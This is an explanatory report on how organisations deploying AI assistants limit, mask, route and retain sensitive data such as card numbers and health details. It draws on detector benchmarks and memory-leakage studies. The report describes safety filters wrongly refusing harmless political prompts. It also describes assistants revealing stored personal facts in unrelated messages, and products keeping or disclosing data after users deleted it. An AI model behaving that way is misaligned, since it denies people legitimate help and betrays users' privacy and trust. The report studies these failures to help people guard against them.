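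Subject limits help an organisation keep to its stated purpose, and they keep the assistant's behaviour in line with its medical disclaimer. They do much less for data minimisation, because people put sensitive details into questions on permitted subjects. The parent's message, for example, is about a water bill, a subject the city built the assistant to handle.

These limits cause wrong refusals. *TWGuard* (2026) tested a general safety filter, Qwen3Guard, on prompts from Taiwan, and the filter wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless ones (3.9%). Eighteen of the 21 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral analysis of the Russia–Ukraine war in the voice of Taiwan's president. A filter adapted to Taiwan wrongly flagged 0.2%. The test covered harmful content rather than subject limits, but a council would face a similar problem with residents who complain about councillors. A crude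 classifier might also block the parent's question about the bill because the message mentions insulin.

Before launch, a deployer has no real messages on which to train a classifier. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) works around this by using a language model to write on-topic and off-topic prompts, but acknowledges that these may not resemble real ones. No message is off topic for an assistant that helps with anything, and the paper also found the method difficult to apply to very open-ended assistants.

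The more basic failure is that a refusal comes after the data have arrived. The message has to leave the resident's device before a classifier on the server can process it, and if the classifier runs on the provider's model, the provider receives the message too. Operators also tend to log refused messages to check for wrong refusals.

GOV.UK Chat, for example, stores a question before a model assesses whether it can answer, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that DSIT, the responsible department, published in October 2025. Before storing a question, software checks it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. The system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so a question about a child's insulin would stay in the database for a year even if the assistant declined to answer it.

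### Pattern rules and the Luhn checksum

GOV.UK Chat's first check is a pattern rule, which searches for text in a particular format, such as an email address, which has an @ sign in the middle and no spaces. DSIT treats any 16 digits without letters between them as a card number. Software can run this check quickly and with little computing power before storing anything, but the check can mistake a 16-digit order number for a card number and miss American Express cards, which have 15 digits.

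A checksum removes most of the false alarms. Card numbers follow the Luhn formula, which anyone can work by hand:

1. Start from the right and double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Doubling the 4 and seven of the 1s in 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s add 8, which brings the total to 30, so the number passes.

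A number can pass the checksum even if no bank issued it. For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of 10, so a random 16-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing. If the city's water meters had 16-digit serial numbers, about a tenth of them would pass and be mistaken for card numbers.

A card number with one mistyped digit always fails the checksum, so a filter that masks only valid numbers would store it. A thief who guessed that one digit was wrong would then have only 16 valid numbers to try. The city should mask anything that looks like a card number, whether or not it passes, and use the checksum to decide which cases staff look at first.

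Tests of pattern rules give very different results. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rules scored 95.5 out of 100 for bank cards and 100 for email addresses on a Russian benchmark. These are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of sensitive items that a detector finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right). *PIIBench* (2026), which merges many datasets, reports that Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used free tool built largely on rules, found none of 23 card numbers.

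The zero may have arisen because Presidio applies the Luhn check, which invented card numbers in test data often fail. Email addresses are easy to recognise, yet Presidio scored only 0.13 out of 1 on them, probably partly because the scoring required an exact match. Neither result predicts how the rules would do on residents' messages.

### Trained recognisers and language models

A trained entity recogniser learns from labelled examples to mark names, addresses or account numbers by the words around them. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes one from the technology company Cisco. Under its labelling rules, the same test card number counts as a card number after "My credit card number is" but not after "Your order number is". A number that someone presents as a card number counts even if it fails the checksum, which is left to later software.

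To compare detectors fairly, Hsu and Berlin adjusted each one until it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real WildChat conversations for each kind of data. They then measured recall on two synthetic test sets. On one, Cisco's detector caught 97.6% of the texts containing a card number, while two larger detectors caught 68.5% and 56.8%. On the other, all three caught at least 97.5%.

The average combines languages with different detection rates. For card, social security and tax numbers together, Cisco's detector found every example in English but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. A city whose residents write in several languages needs a separate figure for each. The detector also covers only 12 kinds of identifier, which don't include illnesses.

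The best comparison of detectors for sensitive facts with no fixed format is *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The table gives recall for its high-sensitivity group, which combines the GDPR's special categories with criminal offences and details such as dates of birth.

| Detector | How it works | Recall on high-sensitivity details |
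|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Pattern rules plus a general name recogniser | 7% |
| GLiNER | Trained recogniser that searches for whichever categories the user names | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained recogniser with eight fixed categories | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with written instructions | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model with written instructions | 77% |

Newer language models may do better than these two. The Privacy Filter's figure overstates how well it works, because much of it comes from broad labels for account and identity numbers, and the filter still struggled with categories such as religion. Even the best system missed nearly a quarter of the details that the law protects most. The human checkers often disagreed about which details belonged in the high-sensitivity group.

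Low precision is the other problem, and it is worst for ordinary numbers and dates. On maths tutoring chats, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured Presidio's recall at 0.75 and its precision at 0.25, because it flagged numbers in the exercises as identifiers. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured the Privacy Filter's precision at 0.62, with dates causing 44.5% of its false alarms. Council conversations are full of collection days, meter readings and amounts owed. If the filter masks "Thursday 17 December", the assistant can't say whether the bins go out that day.

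A deployer can improve on general tools by training a small model on its own messages. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation across 32 datasets, found that such a model outperformed OpenAI's filter once trained on about 500 labelled examples for English text, or about 1,000 for medical text. Only about thirty of the 1,000 conversations in the city's pilot sample would mention health, so staff would have to write or collect more.

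A language-model detector has to read a message to decide whether it is safe to send to the assistant's model. If the model's provider also runs the detector, the provider has already received the mention of insulin. The city can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but that costs money and adds a delay to every reply. Cisco's recogniser took about 20 milliseconds per message on a powerful graphics processor.

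### Masking on the device or on the server

Once software has found a card number, it can reject the whole message, as GOV.UK Chat does, or replace the number with a label. It can also substitute a realistic stand-in, as *SurrogateShield* (2026) does, and then put the original value back in the answer the user sees. The paper reports that no personal detail reached the model in 1,124 queries, though the test queries were the developers' own.

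Rejecting the message protects the card number best but is the worst option for the parent, who has to type everything again and may leave out the illness the second time. Labels and stand-ins can both confuse the model when a message contains several names. Some students in the study by Nezhad and colleagues stopped using stand-ins because the panel replaced every name with the same false one.

Masking can run on the user's device. *Rescriber* (2024) describes an early example, a browser extension that highlights sensitive text in ChatGPT's text box so that the user can remove it before sending. A city can put similar code on its own page so that its servers never receive the numbers the code catches. This helps most with PCI DSS, because it can keep more systems out of scope. But the code can fail in an old browser, and the city can't count what it missed without a second check on the server.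 The city needs both checks, because the one on the server catches more but runs only after the city has received the number.

Some data will pass both checks, for example if a resident writes the number in words, splits it between two messages or uploads a photo of the card. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for the assistant, states that the system will process any personal data its filters don't remove.

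### Details the answer depends on

A card number is easy to mask because the answer almost never depends on its digits. "Can I pay the water bill with this card?" has the same answer whatever the number is. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* advises removing names, addresses and financial details before text reaches the model. This minimises the data the model receives and makes its answers little less useful to the user.

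Health details are different when the question is about health, because the assistant needs them to answer. If a parent asks whether a child can manage on half a dose of insulin and the software replaces "insulin" with "medicine", the assistant can't tell whether the question is about an emergency or something as minor as a missed vitamin tablet. Masking also removes the parent's reason for needing an allowance. The students made the same distinction, and most kept details they thought the chatbot needed.

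A better tool would remove only what the question doesn't need. *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, ACL 2025) describes one based on ideas from contextual integrity. It runs on the user's computer, between the user and the chatbot. A small language model finds details that are not relevant and necessary to the user's goal, and the tool rewrites the prompt without them. In tests on ShareGPT conversations, about 76% of the human evaluators preferred the rewritten prompts.

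The method depends on identifying the goal correctly. A rewriting tool could reasonably reduce the parent's message to "Can I pay my water bill by card?" That protects the son's privacy and the card details and keeps the parent's question, but it deletes what may have been a request for help. The tool would need to show the parent the new version and let them restore the mention of the illness.

*PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect such mistakes. The models it tested were adequate at finding personal data but much worse at judging which details a question needed, particularly when a text involved several people. The water bill message involves two people, and the detail about the son matters only if the parent wants more than a way to pay.

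### Handing over to a form

An organisation can also stop collecting regulated data in the chat and send the user to a channel built for that data. A parent who asks to pay gets a link to the payment page. A hospital's assistant can send a patient to the portal that its HIPAA agreements already cover. Like the bookshop's order form, these channels let the organisation settle its legal duties in advance. The allowances form can collect explicit consent and the son's age, and only from people who apply.

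A more restrictive version puts the structure into the chat itself. DVLA's *Contact Centre Chatbot service* describes a chatbot that gives customers of the UK's driver and vehicle licensing agency a menu of enquiries and replies with scripted answers, much like a telephone menu. A menu collects less unexpected information than a text box, but it has no option for a parent who has run out of insulin and can't decide which bill to pay.

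Handing over slows users down, because they have to leave the conversation, perhaps log in, and enter details again. It also disappoints people who expected the assistant to deal with everything. According to the Government Digital Service, people who tried GOV.UK Chat wanted something closer to an adviser with access to their records. The assistant has no access to the data people give to other government services, and the Government Digital Service plans to add a hand-over.

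Hand-offs lack benchmarks comparable to those for detectors, so the city has to measure its own hand-offs. It can count how many people pay after receiving the payment link, and how many still type a card number into the chat.

When the link fails, it is usually because it comes too late. The parent typed the card number in the first message, before the assistant could offer a link. A "Pay a bill" button next to the text box would reach some of those people earlier. The transfer can also pass the card number on to the allowances team if the software sends the whole conversation with the request. The city should send only the fields that the team needs.

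### The test message under all four

| Strategy | What happens to the parent's message | What still reaches the city |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The parent may ignore it, or obey it and leave out the insulin | Probably everything |
| Subject limit | The message passes, because bills are in scope | Everything, even if a classifier wrongly refuses it |
| Detection and masking | Code in the browser replaces the card number with a note; a server check looks for anything missed | The illness and the request to pay |
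| Hand-off | The assistant links to the payment page and offers the allowances form | Whatever the parent typed before the link appeared |

The city should use all four, but rely mainly on masking for the card number and on the hand-off for the payment. The model then receives "My son's insulin ran out; can I pay the water bill with card (number removed)?" The mention of insulin should stay, because the assistant's advice on urgent help depends on it.

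## Accepting any message and sorting it afterwards

Masking the card number leaves the mention of insulin in the parent's message, as the city intends. A deployer therefore also needs a way to handle regulated data it deliberately lets in. It can apply strict rules to every conversation, keep sensitive subjects in a separate compartment, or label each message on arrival and attach rules to the label.

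### Strict rules for every conversation

If the city treats every message as though it contained health data, nobody has to find the 1,500 conversations a month that do. A mention of insulin that software would have missed is protected too. The city signs a business associate agreement if HIPAA binds it, arranges for the provider to store nothing, forbids training on the messages, and limits which staff can open a log.

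Providers sell these protections separately, and each has exceptions. The table gives a detailed example, OpenAI's terms for its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models). It draws on OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* and its published data terms for developers.

| Term | What the deployer gets | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Business associate agreement | HIPAA cover for listed products, including the API and ChatGPT for Healthcare | Live web search; "improved memory", which learns from past chats |
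| No training | The default for API data since March 2023 | Data the customer chooses to share |
| Zero data retention, which OpenAI must approve | Messages stay out of the abuse-monitoring logs, where they otherwise remain for up to 30 days | Features that store files or conversations; outside services connected to the assistant |
| European data region | Storage and processing in Europe | Account and usage data; newer models cost 10% more |

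A hospital can sign the agreement and still have patients' messages on OpenAI's computers, because the agreement covers some features that store data. OpenAI doesn't offer the agreement for ChatGPT Business, and warns that signing it doesn't by itself make a customer's application compliant. After written notice, it may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep messages that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. The city should make sure such a notice reaches whoever maintains its privacy notice.

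The bigger difficulty is that no single rule is the strictest for every message. The safest treatment of a health detail is to delete it at once, but the strictest rule for a formal complaint may require keeping it for six years. A city that applied the health rule to everything would destroy official records. A provider that receives a card number also remains in scope for PCI DSS even if it retains nothing. And the provider's promises don't give the city an Article 9 exception for the city's own copies.

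Strict rules therefore suit the provider's side of the arrangement, where the city has no use for a second copy. The city loses little under them, because an assistant that answers questions about bins doesn't need live web search. Somebody who uses a consumer chatbot every day would notice the missing features much sooner.

### ChatGPT's health space

A compartment is one part of a service with strict rules that don't apply to the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced one on 7 January, a separate space with its own chats, files and memories, where users could connect medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. OpenAI didn't train its models on conversations there, and its *What is ChatGPT Health?* ruled out using them for adverts.

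When answering a question in the health space, ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, but it couldn't use anything from the health space in ordinary chats. If somebody raised a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving to the health space.

According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access to ChatGPT's separate health space took place outside it. They were early testers, many from a waiting list for a health feature, so the general public would probably have used the space even less. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, a member of OpenAI's health team says the separate space "really wasn't working" because people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their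 lives.

OpenAI redesigned the feature and began releasing it to adults across the United States on 23 July.

| | January design | July design |
|---|---|---|
| Connected medical records | ChatGPT uses them only in the health space | ChatGPT can use them in any chat, and asks permission each time unless the user chooses "always allow" |
| Memories from health chats | Stay in the health space | Can personalise later chats |
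| Health question in an ordinary chat | ChatGPT suggests moving; otherwise the ordinary rules apply | The ordinary rules apply unless the chat uses connected data |
| No training or adverts | Covers everything in the health space | Covers connected data and any conversation that uses them |

The July design doesn't create memories directly from connected records. ChatGPT also runs an extra check before it sends health information through another connected service, for example when a user shares a training plan with a running partner. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes that source's data from its systems within 30 days, but any of that data already in a chat stays there until the user deletes the chat.

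Protection from training now depends on where a fact came from. If ChatGPT looks up a blood test in a connected record, OpenAI won't train on that conversation, whatever the user's settings. If the user types the same result into a chat that doesn't use connected data, the user's general training setting applies. Software can always detect whether it has opened a connected record, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess whether a message is about health. But the rule doesn't protect a parent who types that the insulin has run out. OpenAI could also change this rule in six months, because each company outside HIPAA sets its own rules for health data, as a privacy lawyer points out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

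A compartment works better where people already have to go through a set entry point, such as the login page of a hospital portal. The city's allowances form is a small compartment of this kind. A second chat box labelled "health" on the council's website would probably work no better than OpenAI's first design.

### Labelling each message on arrival

Labelling doesn't ask users to sort their own messages. For the city it would work as follows:

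1. Software masks card numbers and holds the rest of the message in temporary memory.
2. A classifier gives the message one or more labels, such as "health" or "possible record".
3. A table approved by the city's lawyers turns the labels into rules on storage, memory, tools and recipients.
4. The assistant answers under those rules.
5. After each new message, the software labels the whole conversation again, since "he's eight" means little until somebody has mentioned insulin.
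6. Every copy, including summaries and samples for review, carries the labels with it.

The city's rules might look like this:

| Label | Storage | Memory | Tools the assistant may use | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One day | Settings the resident chooses | Account lookup, bin calendar | Billing staff; reviewers of samples |
| Health | One day, and never in the review sample | Nothing | Account lookup, allowances form | Allowances team, if the resident agrees |
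| Login details | Software removes them first | Nothing | Link to the password page | Nobody |
| Possible record | Records store, for the scheduled period | Nothing | As for the other labels | Records staff |
| Danger to life | Until staff close the incident | Nothing | Emergency contacts | Staff on duty |

The parent's message would get three of these labels, and their storage rules conflict, so the city has to decide in advance which rules take priority. In this case, the allowance request goes to the records store, staff on duty can see the message until they close the incident, and the other copies are deleted after a day.

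The classifier will make many mistakes. Suppose it catches 77% of the conversations that mention health, the share of sensitive details that the best detector caught in Vats and colleagues' comparison. It would miss 345 of the 1,500 such conversations each month. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 48,500, it would raise 970 false alarms, and nearly half of its health labels would be wrong.

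The harm depends on the label and the direction of the error. If the classifier misses a mention of health, a reviewer may read about a neighbour's son. A false health label exposes nothing, but it makes the service worse. Under the rules in the table, a mislabelled chat about bins would lose the bin calendar and the resident's saved settings, and would be left out of the accuracy checks. Mistakes about records are harder to undo. If 2% of conversations are records, the city receives 1,000 a month, and it would destroy 100 of them each month if the classifier missed a tenth. If the classifier labelled trivial chats as records, the city would keep them for years.

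The city should therefore set a different threshold for each label. The danger label should apply on slight evidence, and the assistant should give urgent advice about insulin even if the label is missing. Messages that might be records can wait in a restricted queue until somebody checks them, but the city then needs an Article 9 exception for any health details in the queue.

Deleting a message afterwards may also leave copies of its information in place. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) notes that an assistant with long-term storage may copy the same information into summaries, caches and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

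Providers also base rules on labels. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material. The exception is easy to defend, but a false alarm would mean that a stranger reviews a family's photograph.

### How memory undoes the separation

A language model keeps nothing between replies, so the application built around it provides the memory, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. The application stores material from past chats, often as embeddings. When a new message arrives, the application searches for stored material that seems relevant and inserts the matches into the prompt. Some assistants skip the search and add a list of stored facts to the start of every conversation.

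By then the old detail is just more text in the prompt. Unless the developers have kept its label, the model can't tell whether it came from a chat about illness or one about parking. Suppose the city's assistant had stored the mention of insulin. Months later, the parent asks for help with a letter to a neighbour who keeps blocking the drive, and the draft explains that the family needs the car because their son is diabetic. The new request didn't mention health, so a classifier checking messages on arrival would not have labelled it.

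Memory undermines the other strategies in the same way, because it moves details out of the compartments they belong in and keeps information that a one-day deletion rule was supposed to remove. OpenAI's terms for healthcare customers reflect this problem by leaving "improved memory" off by default and requiring administrators who turn it on to keep patient information out of it.

### Testing what models do with stored details

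In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how often models put stored details in the wrong message. They invented ten people, each with about 147 facts covering health, money, housing, legal trouble and other parts of life. They paired each person with about 46 tasks, such as asking a bank for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. For each task, a model received all the person's facts as memories and wrote the message.

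They asked GPT-5 to judge whether each fact belonged in each message from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They scored only the pairs of facts and messages on which all the judgments agreed. On average, a task had about seven facts that belonged in the message and 84 that should be left out. DeepSeek-R1 then checked which facts appeared in each message.

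The benchmark has two scores. Violation is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
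| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A violation score of 25% for GPT-5 means that a quarter of the facts had leaked at least once by the end, not that a quarter of its messages leaked something. If a fact has a probability *p* of appearing in one attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 2% chance per attempt becomes nearly 10% after five attempts. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. This measure is harsh but fair for memory, because a person uses the same assistant for years and can't take back a disclosure to an employer.

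The models usually chose the right subject but included too much of it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14% of those the model should have left out. Other messages gave a benefits office the case number of a divorce and told an emergency room about a withheld bonus. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks, but the messages left out more of what the recipient needed. Adding irrelevant facts to memory increased the leaks without making the messages more complete.

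The figures are limited because the people are invented, GPT-5 helped set the standard by which it was judged, and the tasks involve one message and no tools. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the facts make sense only alongside others, and that much of the published data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. On the other hand, the benchmark may miss some leaks, because the checker counted a fact only if the message stated it in full. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that an adversary could sometimes infer that a model had a certain memory from text that never mentioned it.

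Training can reduce leaks or make them worse. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, leaked about 26% of facts after 48 tasks. An earlier training method lowered this to 21%, and the paper's own method kept it under 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may reveal private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A deployer who fine-tunes a model to be friendlier should therefore test its handling of memories again.

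*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested commercial products instead of bare models. In June and July 2026 the researchers created free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika for two invented people with 83 personal attributes each. They chatted without asking the assistants to remember anything, deleted the chat history, and checked what remained in memory. ChatGPT had kept 67 of the 83 attributes (81%), Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. Asking directly about each attribute revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the products' memory pages showed.

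Pasted text made the assistants store more. When it contained phrases such as "remember this", the share Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%, and the share Claude stored rose from 31% to 47%. Someone who pastes in a letter for editing can trigger this unintentionally. The assistants were more careful with identifiers such as social security numbers than with information about health or sexuality, a weakness similar to that of masking software.

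After Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories and waited 48 hours, every product still revealed something in some tests, from an average of 2% of answers for Claude to 18% for ChatGPT. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but guessing is unlikely to produce a condition as specific as ulcerative colitis. In a separate test with prompts designed to draw out memories, Gemini sent emails that disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, although the current conversation contained none of them. The tests covered only two invented people, and companies change these products often, but the results are reason enough not to treat a delete button as proof of deletion.

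### Choosing a combination

The table compares the three strategies above with warnings, subject limits, masking and hand-offs to a form.

| Strategy | Rules helped | Residual risk | Cost to users | Cost to the deployer | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | GDPR duty to inform; PCI DSS measures against stray card numbers | People who ignore it | Small, though some hold back useful facts | Very low | Any assistant, alongside other measures |
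| Subject limits | Purpose limitation; medical device law | Sensitive details in permitted questions | Wrong refusals | Moderate | Assistants with a narrow job |
| Detection and masking | PCI DSS; minimisation | Facts with no fixed format | Worse answers if it hides a needed detail | Moderate | Card numbers and passwords |
| Hand-off to a form | PCI DSS; HIPAA; GDPR consent | Anything typed before the link appears | Extra steps | Low if the form exists | Payments and applications |
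| Strict rules for all | HIPAA; GDPR limits on storage | Destroyed records; the deployer's own copies | No memory and fewer features | Contract work; faults are harder to trace | Hospitals; the provider's side of most services |
| Compartments | HIPAA; purpose limitation | Details typed outside; memory that crosses over | Moving between spaces | Separate storage and permissions | Services behind a login |
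| Labels on arrival | Records law; GDPR rules on storage and access | Missed labels; copies without labels | Wrong treatment after a wrong label | High, including staff to check doubtful cases | Mixed messages that need different retention |

The city should keep masking and the hand-off as its first measures, and buy zero retention and a ban on training for everything that reaches the provider. It can then use labels only to pick out possible records, emergencies and chats that reviewers shouldn't see. If a health label is missing, the provider still keeps nothing and the city still deletes its working copy after a day. The assistant shouldn't have free-form memory. A resident who wants replies in Polish can choose that from a list, and the city knows exactly what the list can contain.

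A hospital has less to sort because nearly every conversation may concern someone's health. It should put the assistant behind the patient portal's login and apply strict rules to every conversation, under a business associate agreement that covers every feature it turns on. Zero retention should apply only to the provider, since the hospital has to keep messages that belong in the patient's medical record. That record can also replace the assistant's memory. If the assistant looks up a child's current insulin dose there when a parent asks, the hospital's existing access controls apply and staff can correct an error in one place. The hospital still needs to mask card numbers.

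A consumer chatbot can't copy either arrangement, because its users want memory and long histories, and it has no payment page or allowances team to send them to. The provider should label health conversations wherever they happen, treat doubtful ones as health, and ask before using a health memory in a chat about something else. But labels alone would leave many conversations unprotected. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. If each had one such conversation and a classifier missed a tenth of them, more than 30 million conversations a week would fall under the ordinary rules. Those rules therefore matter more than the classifier, and the simplest way to improve them is to train only on the chats of users who have opted in. The company would have less training data, but the parent's sentence would be protected even if no software recognised it as about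 health.

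## Testing the limits and dealing with failures

A deployer can measure what share of sensitive messages its filter misses by using a seeded test set, a collection of invented messages in which staff have planted sensitive details and noted what the system should do with each. Until it tests its own filter, it can only assume a rate or use a figure from somebody else's test. The sample of real chats that the city reads before launch contains too few sensitive messages to measure the rate.

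### Building the test set

The city's test messages should be about bin collections and bills, because a filter that detects a mention of an illness in a medical question may miss it in a request about a water meter.

| Kind of message | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "I'm diabetic and can't pay my water bill" | Apply the health label |
| Indirect | "She's on the machine three nights a week and it uses gallons of water" | Apply the health label |
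| Misspelt | "my sons inslin ran out" | Apply the health label |
| Another language | "Synowi skończyła się insulina" (the insulin message in Polish) | Apply the health label |
| Uploaded file | A photo of a hospital letter, attached to a request for more time to pay | Read the text in the photo, then apply the label |
| Third party | "My neighbour has dementia and puts her bins out on the wrong day" | Apply the health label |
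| Harmless look-alike | "Do you give allowances to people with diabetes?" | Apply no health label |

The last row is easy to forget, and without it the city can't measure false alarms.

Partial details, such as initials or the last four digits of an identity number, should be tested separately from complete ones. In tests by Vats and colleagues, Presidio, the tool built largely on pattern rules, found 23% of the complete details and 2% of the partial ones, while the two language models found 78% and 84% of the partial ones. Altered spellings are also harder to detect. In *Meddies-PII* (2026), the strongest rival detector averaged an F1 score of about 0.66 on fifteen outside benchmarks but 0.54 on the developers' own benchmark, which includes deliberately distorted text. The developers' model scored 0.88 there, which is less impressive because they also built the test.

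Five languages, three kinds of spelling, three ways of sending a message, two degrees of directness and two possible subjects (the user or somebody else) make 180 combinations. Vats and colleagues faced almost 10.9 million and settled for a set in which nearly every pair of features occurs together at least once. The city can cover every pair with about 15 messages, but these may miss a fault that appears only when three features occur together, such as a misspelt Polish word in a photo.

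Staff shouldn't copy residents' real messages into the test set. *MultiGraSCCo* (2026) describes a multilingual anonymisation benchmark made without real personal data, and *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) presents synthetic dialogues in several languages. However, Vats and colleagues warn that generated messages may name an illness more plainly than people do, and they haven't measured how well results on synthetic text predict results on real text. The city can make its invented messages more realistic by modelling them on the pilot's real disclosures, with the details changed.

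### Thresholds and retest dates

The city needs a separate threshold for each category because an average score can hide that a filter is excellent with card numbers but poor with health information. It should set the thresholds before it sees any results. They are the city's own choices, based on its assumed volumes and the assumption that 2% of conversations are official records.

| Category | Lowest recall | Highest false-alarm rate | Expected result each month |
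|---|---|---|---|
| Card numbers | 99% | 0.5% | 1 missed; about 250 other chats wrongly masked |
| Health details | 95% | 1% | 75 missed; 485 wrongly flagged |
| Possible records | 98% | 2% | 20 missed; 980 extra messages for staff to check |

The health threshold is ambitious, given the 77% that the best general detector managed on highly sensitive details.

A small test can't show whether a filter meets its threshold. If the filter catches 95 of 100 seeded health messages, its true recall is probably between 89% and 98%. For the city, that range means about 30 to 170 missed conversations a month. To show that recall on card numbers is at least 99%, the city needs to test about 300 seeded numbers without a miss.

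Recall also changes when the software changes. A new model may handle Polish better and photos worse, or start prompting users for card numbers. The city should run the whole test before switching models, and keep the old one if any category fails. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the city should also run the test on a fixed date, such as the first Monday of each quarter. Whoever approves a change should write the next test date on the same form.

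To test deletion as well as detection, some of the test messages should go through the live assistant, each containing an unusual invented phrase. Staff can search the logs, backups and analytics for the phrase a day later, and again after the deletion date.

### A better filter or a shorter log

With 95% recall, the filter catches 1,425 of the 1,500 health conversations a month and misses 75. With a 1% false-alarm rate on the other 48,500, it wrongly flags 485. So 1,425 of its 1,910 alarms are correct, a precision of about 75%.

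A vendor could honestly advertise a much higher precision for the same filter. On a test set that is half health messages and half harmless ones, it would catch 95% of the health messages and flag 1% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. If only 0.2% of conversations contained health messages, its precision would be about 16%. Precision depends on how common the sensitive messages are, so the city should ask vendors for recall and the false-alarm rate, and calculate precision from its own volumes.

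Suppose the city removes health details from the conversations the filter flags and stores all other conversations as ordinary logs. If the filter misses 5% of 1,500 health conversations a month, logs kept for 12 months will contain 1,500 × 0.05 × 12 = 900 missed conversations. Logs kept for 30 days will contain about 75.

| Filter's recall | Kept 12 months | Kept 30 days | Kept one day |
|---|---|---|---|
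| 77% | 4,140 | 345 | About 12 |
| 95% | 900 | 75 | 2 or 3 |
| 99% | 180 | 15 | 0 or 1 |

A mediocre filter with a 30-day log leaves a smaller number of missed conversations in storage than a good filter with a 12-month log. Cutting the city's log from a year to 30 days would reduce that number as much as raising recall from 95% to about 99.6%. No detector in the published comparisons comes near that recall on health details, while changing the deletion date takes an afternoon.

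The advantage of short retention has limits. The table shows only what somebody could steal or release on one day. An intruder who watched the log all year would collect all 900 conversations however quickly the city deleted them. Backups can also cancel this advantage. If the city deletes chats after a day but keeps backups for 90 days, the backups will still hold about 225 missed conversations. Short retention also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the city may learn of an intrusion after it has deleted the messages that would identify the victims. The city should keep the record of who opened which conversation for longer than the conversations.

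### When something gets through

Suppose a reviewer checking answers about bills opens a chat that the filter let through and reads that the user's son has run out of insulin. To contain the exposure, staff first close the sample to other reviewers, pause any export that copies the log elsewhere, and save the record of who has opened the chat. They should send the privacy team a reference number instead of pasting the message into an email, which would create more copies.

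Next they decide whether the missed label led to a breach. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* defines a breach as a security incident leading to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A missed label isn't a breach if the only person who saw the message was a reviewer with permission to read it, though keeping the message may still infringe other GDPR rules. If the sample went to a contractor who shouldn't have had it, the city has a breach. The city must document every breach, including those it doesn't report.

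The GDPR sets two thresholds for reporting a breach, as Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* explains. The organisation must tell the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the people affected only when a high risk is likely. American rules and card contracts have their own tests.

| Rule | Whom to tell, and by when | What triggers it |
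|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible; the people affected without undue delay | A risk for the authority; a high risk for the people affected |
| HIPAA | The people affected within 60 days of discovery; HHS by the same date for 500 or more people, otherwise within 60 days of the end of the year | A breach of unsecured health information, unless an assessment finds a low probability of compromise |
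| FTC Health Breach Notification Rule | The people affected within 60 days; the FTC at the same time for 500 or more people, otherwise within 60 days of the end of the year | Unauthorised access or sharing by a company that the rule covers |
| Card contract | The acquirer, usually at once or within 24 hours | A suspected compromise of card data |

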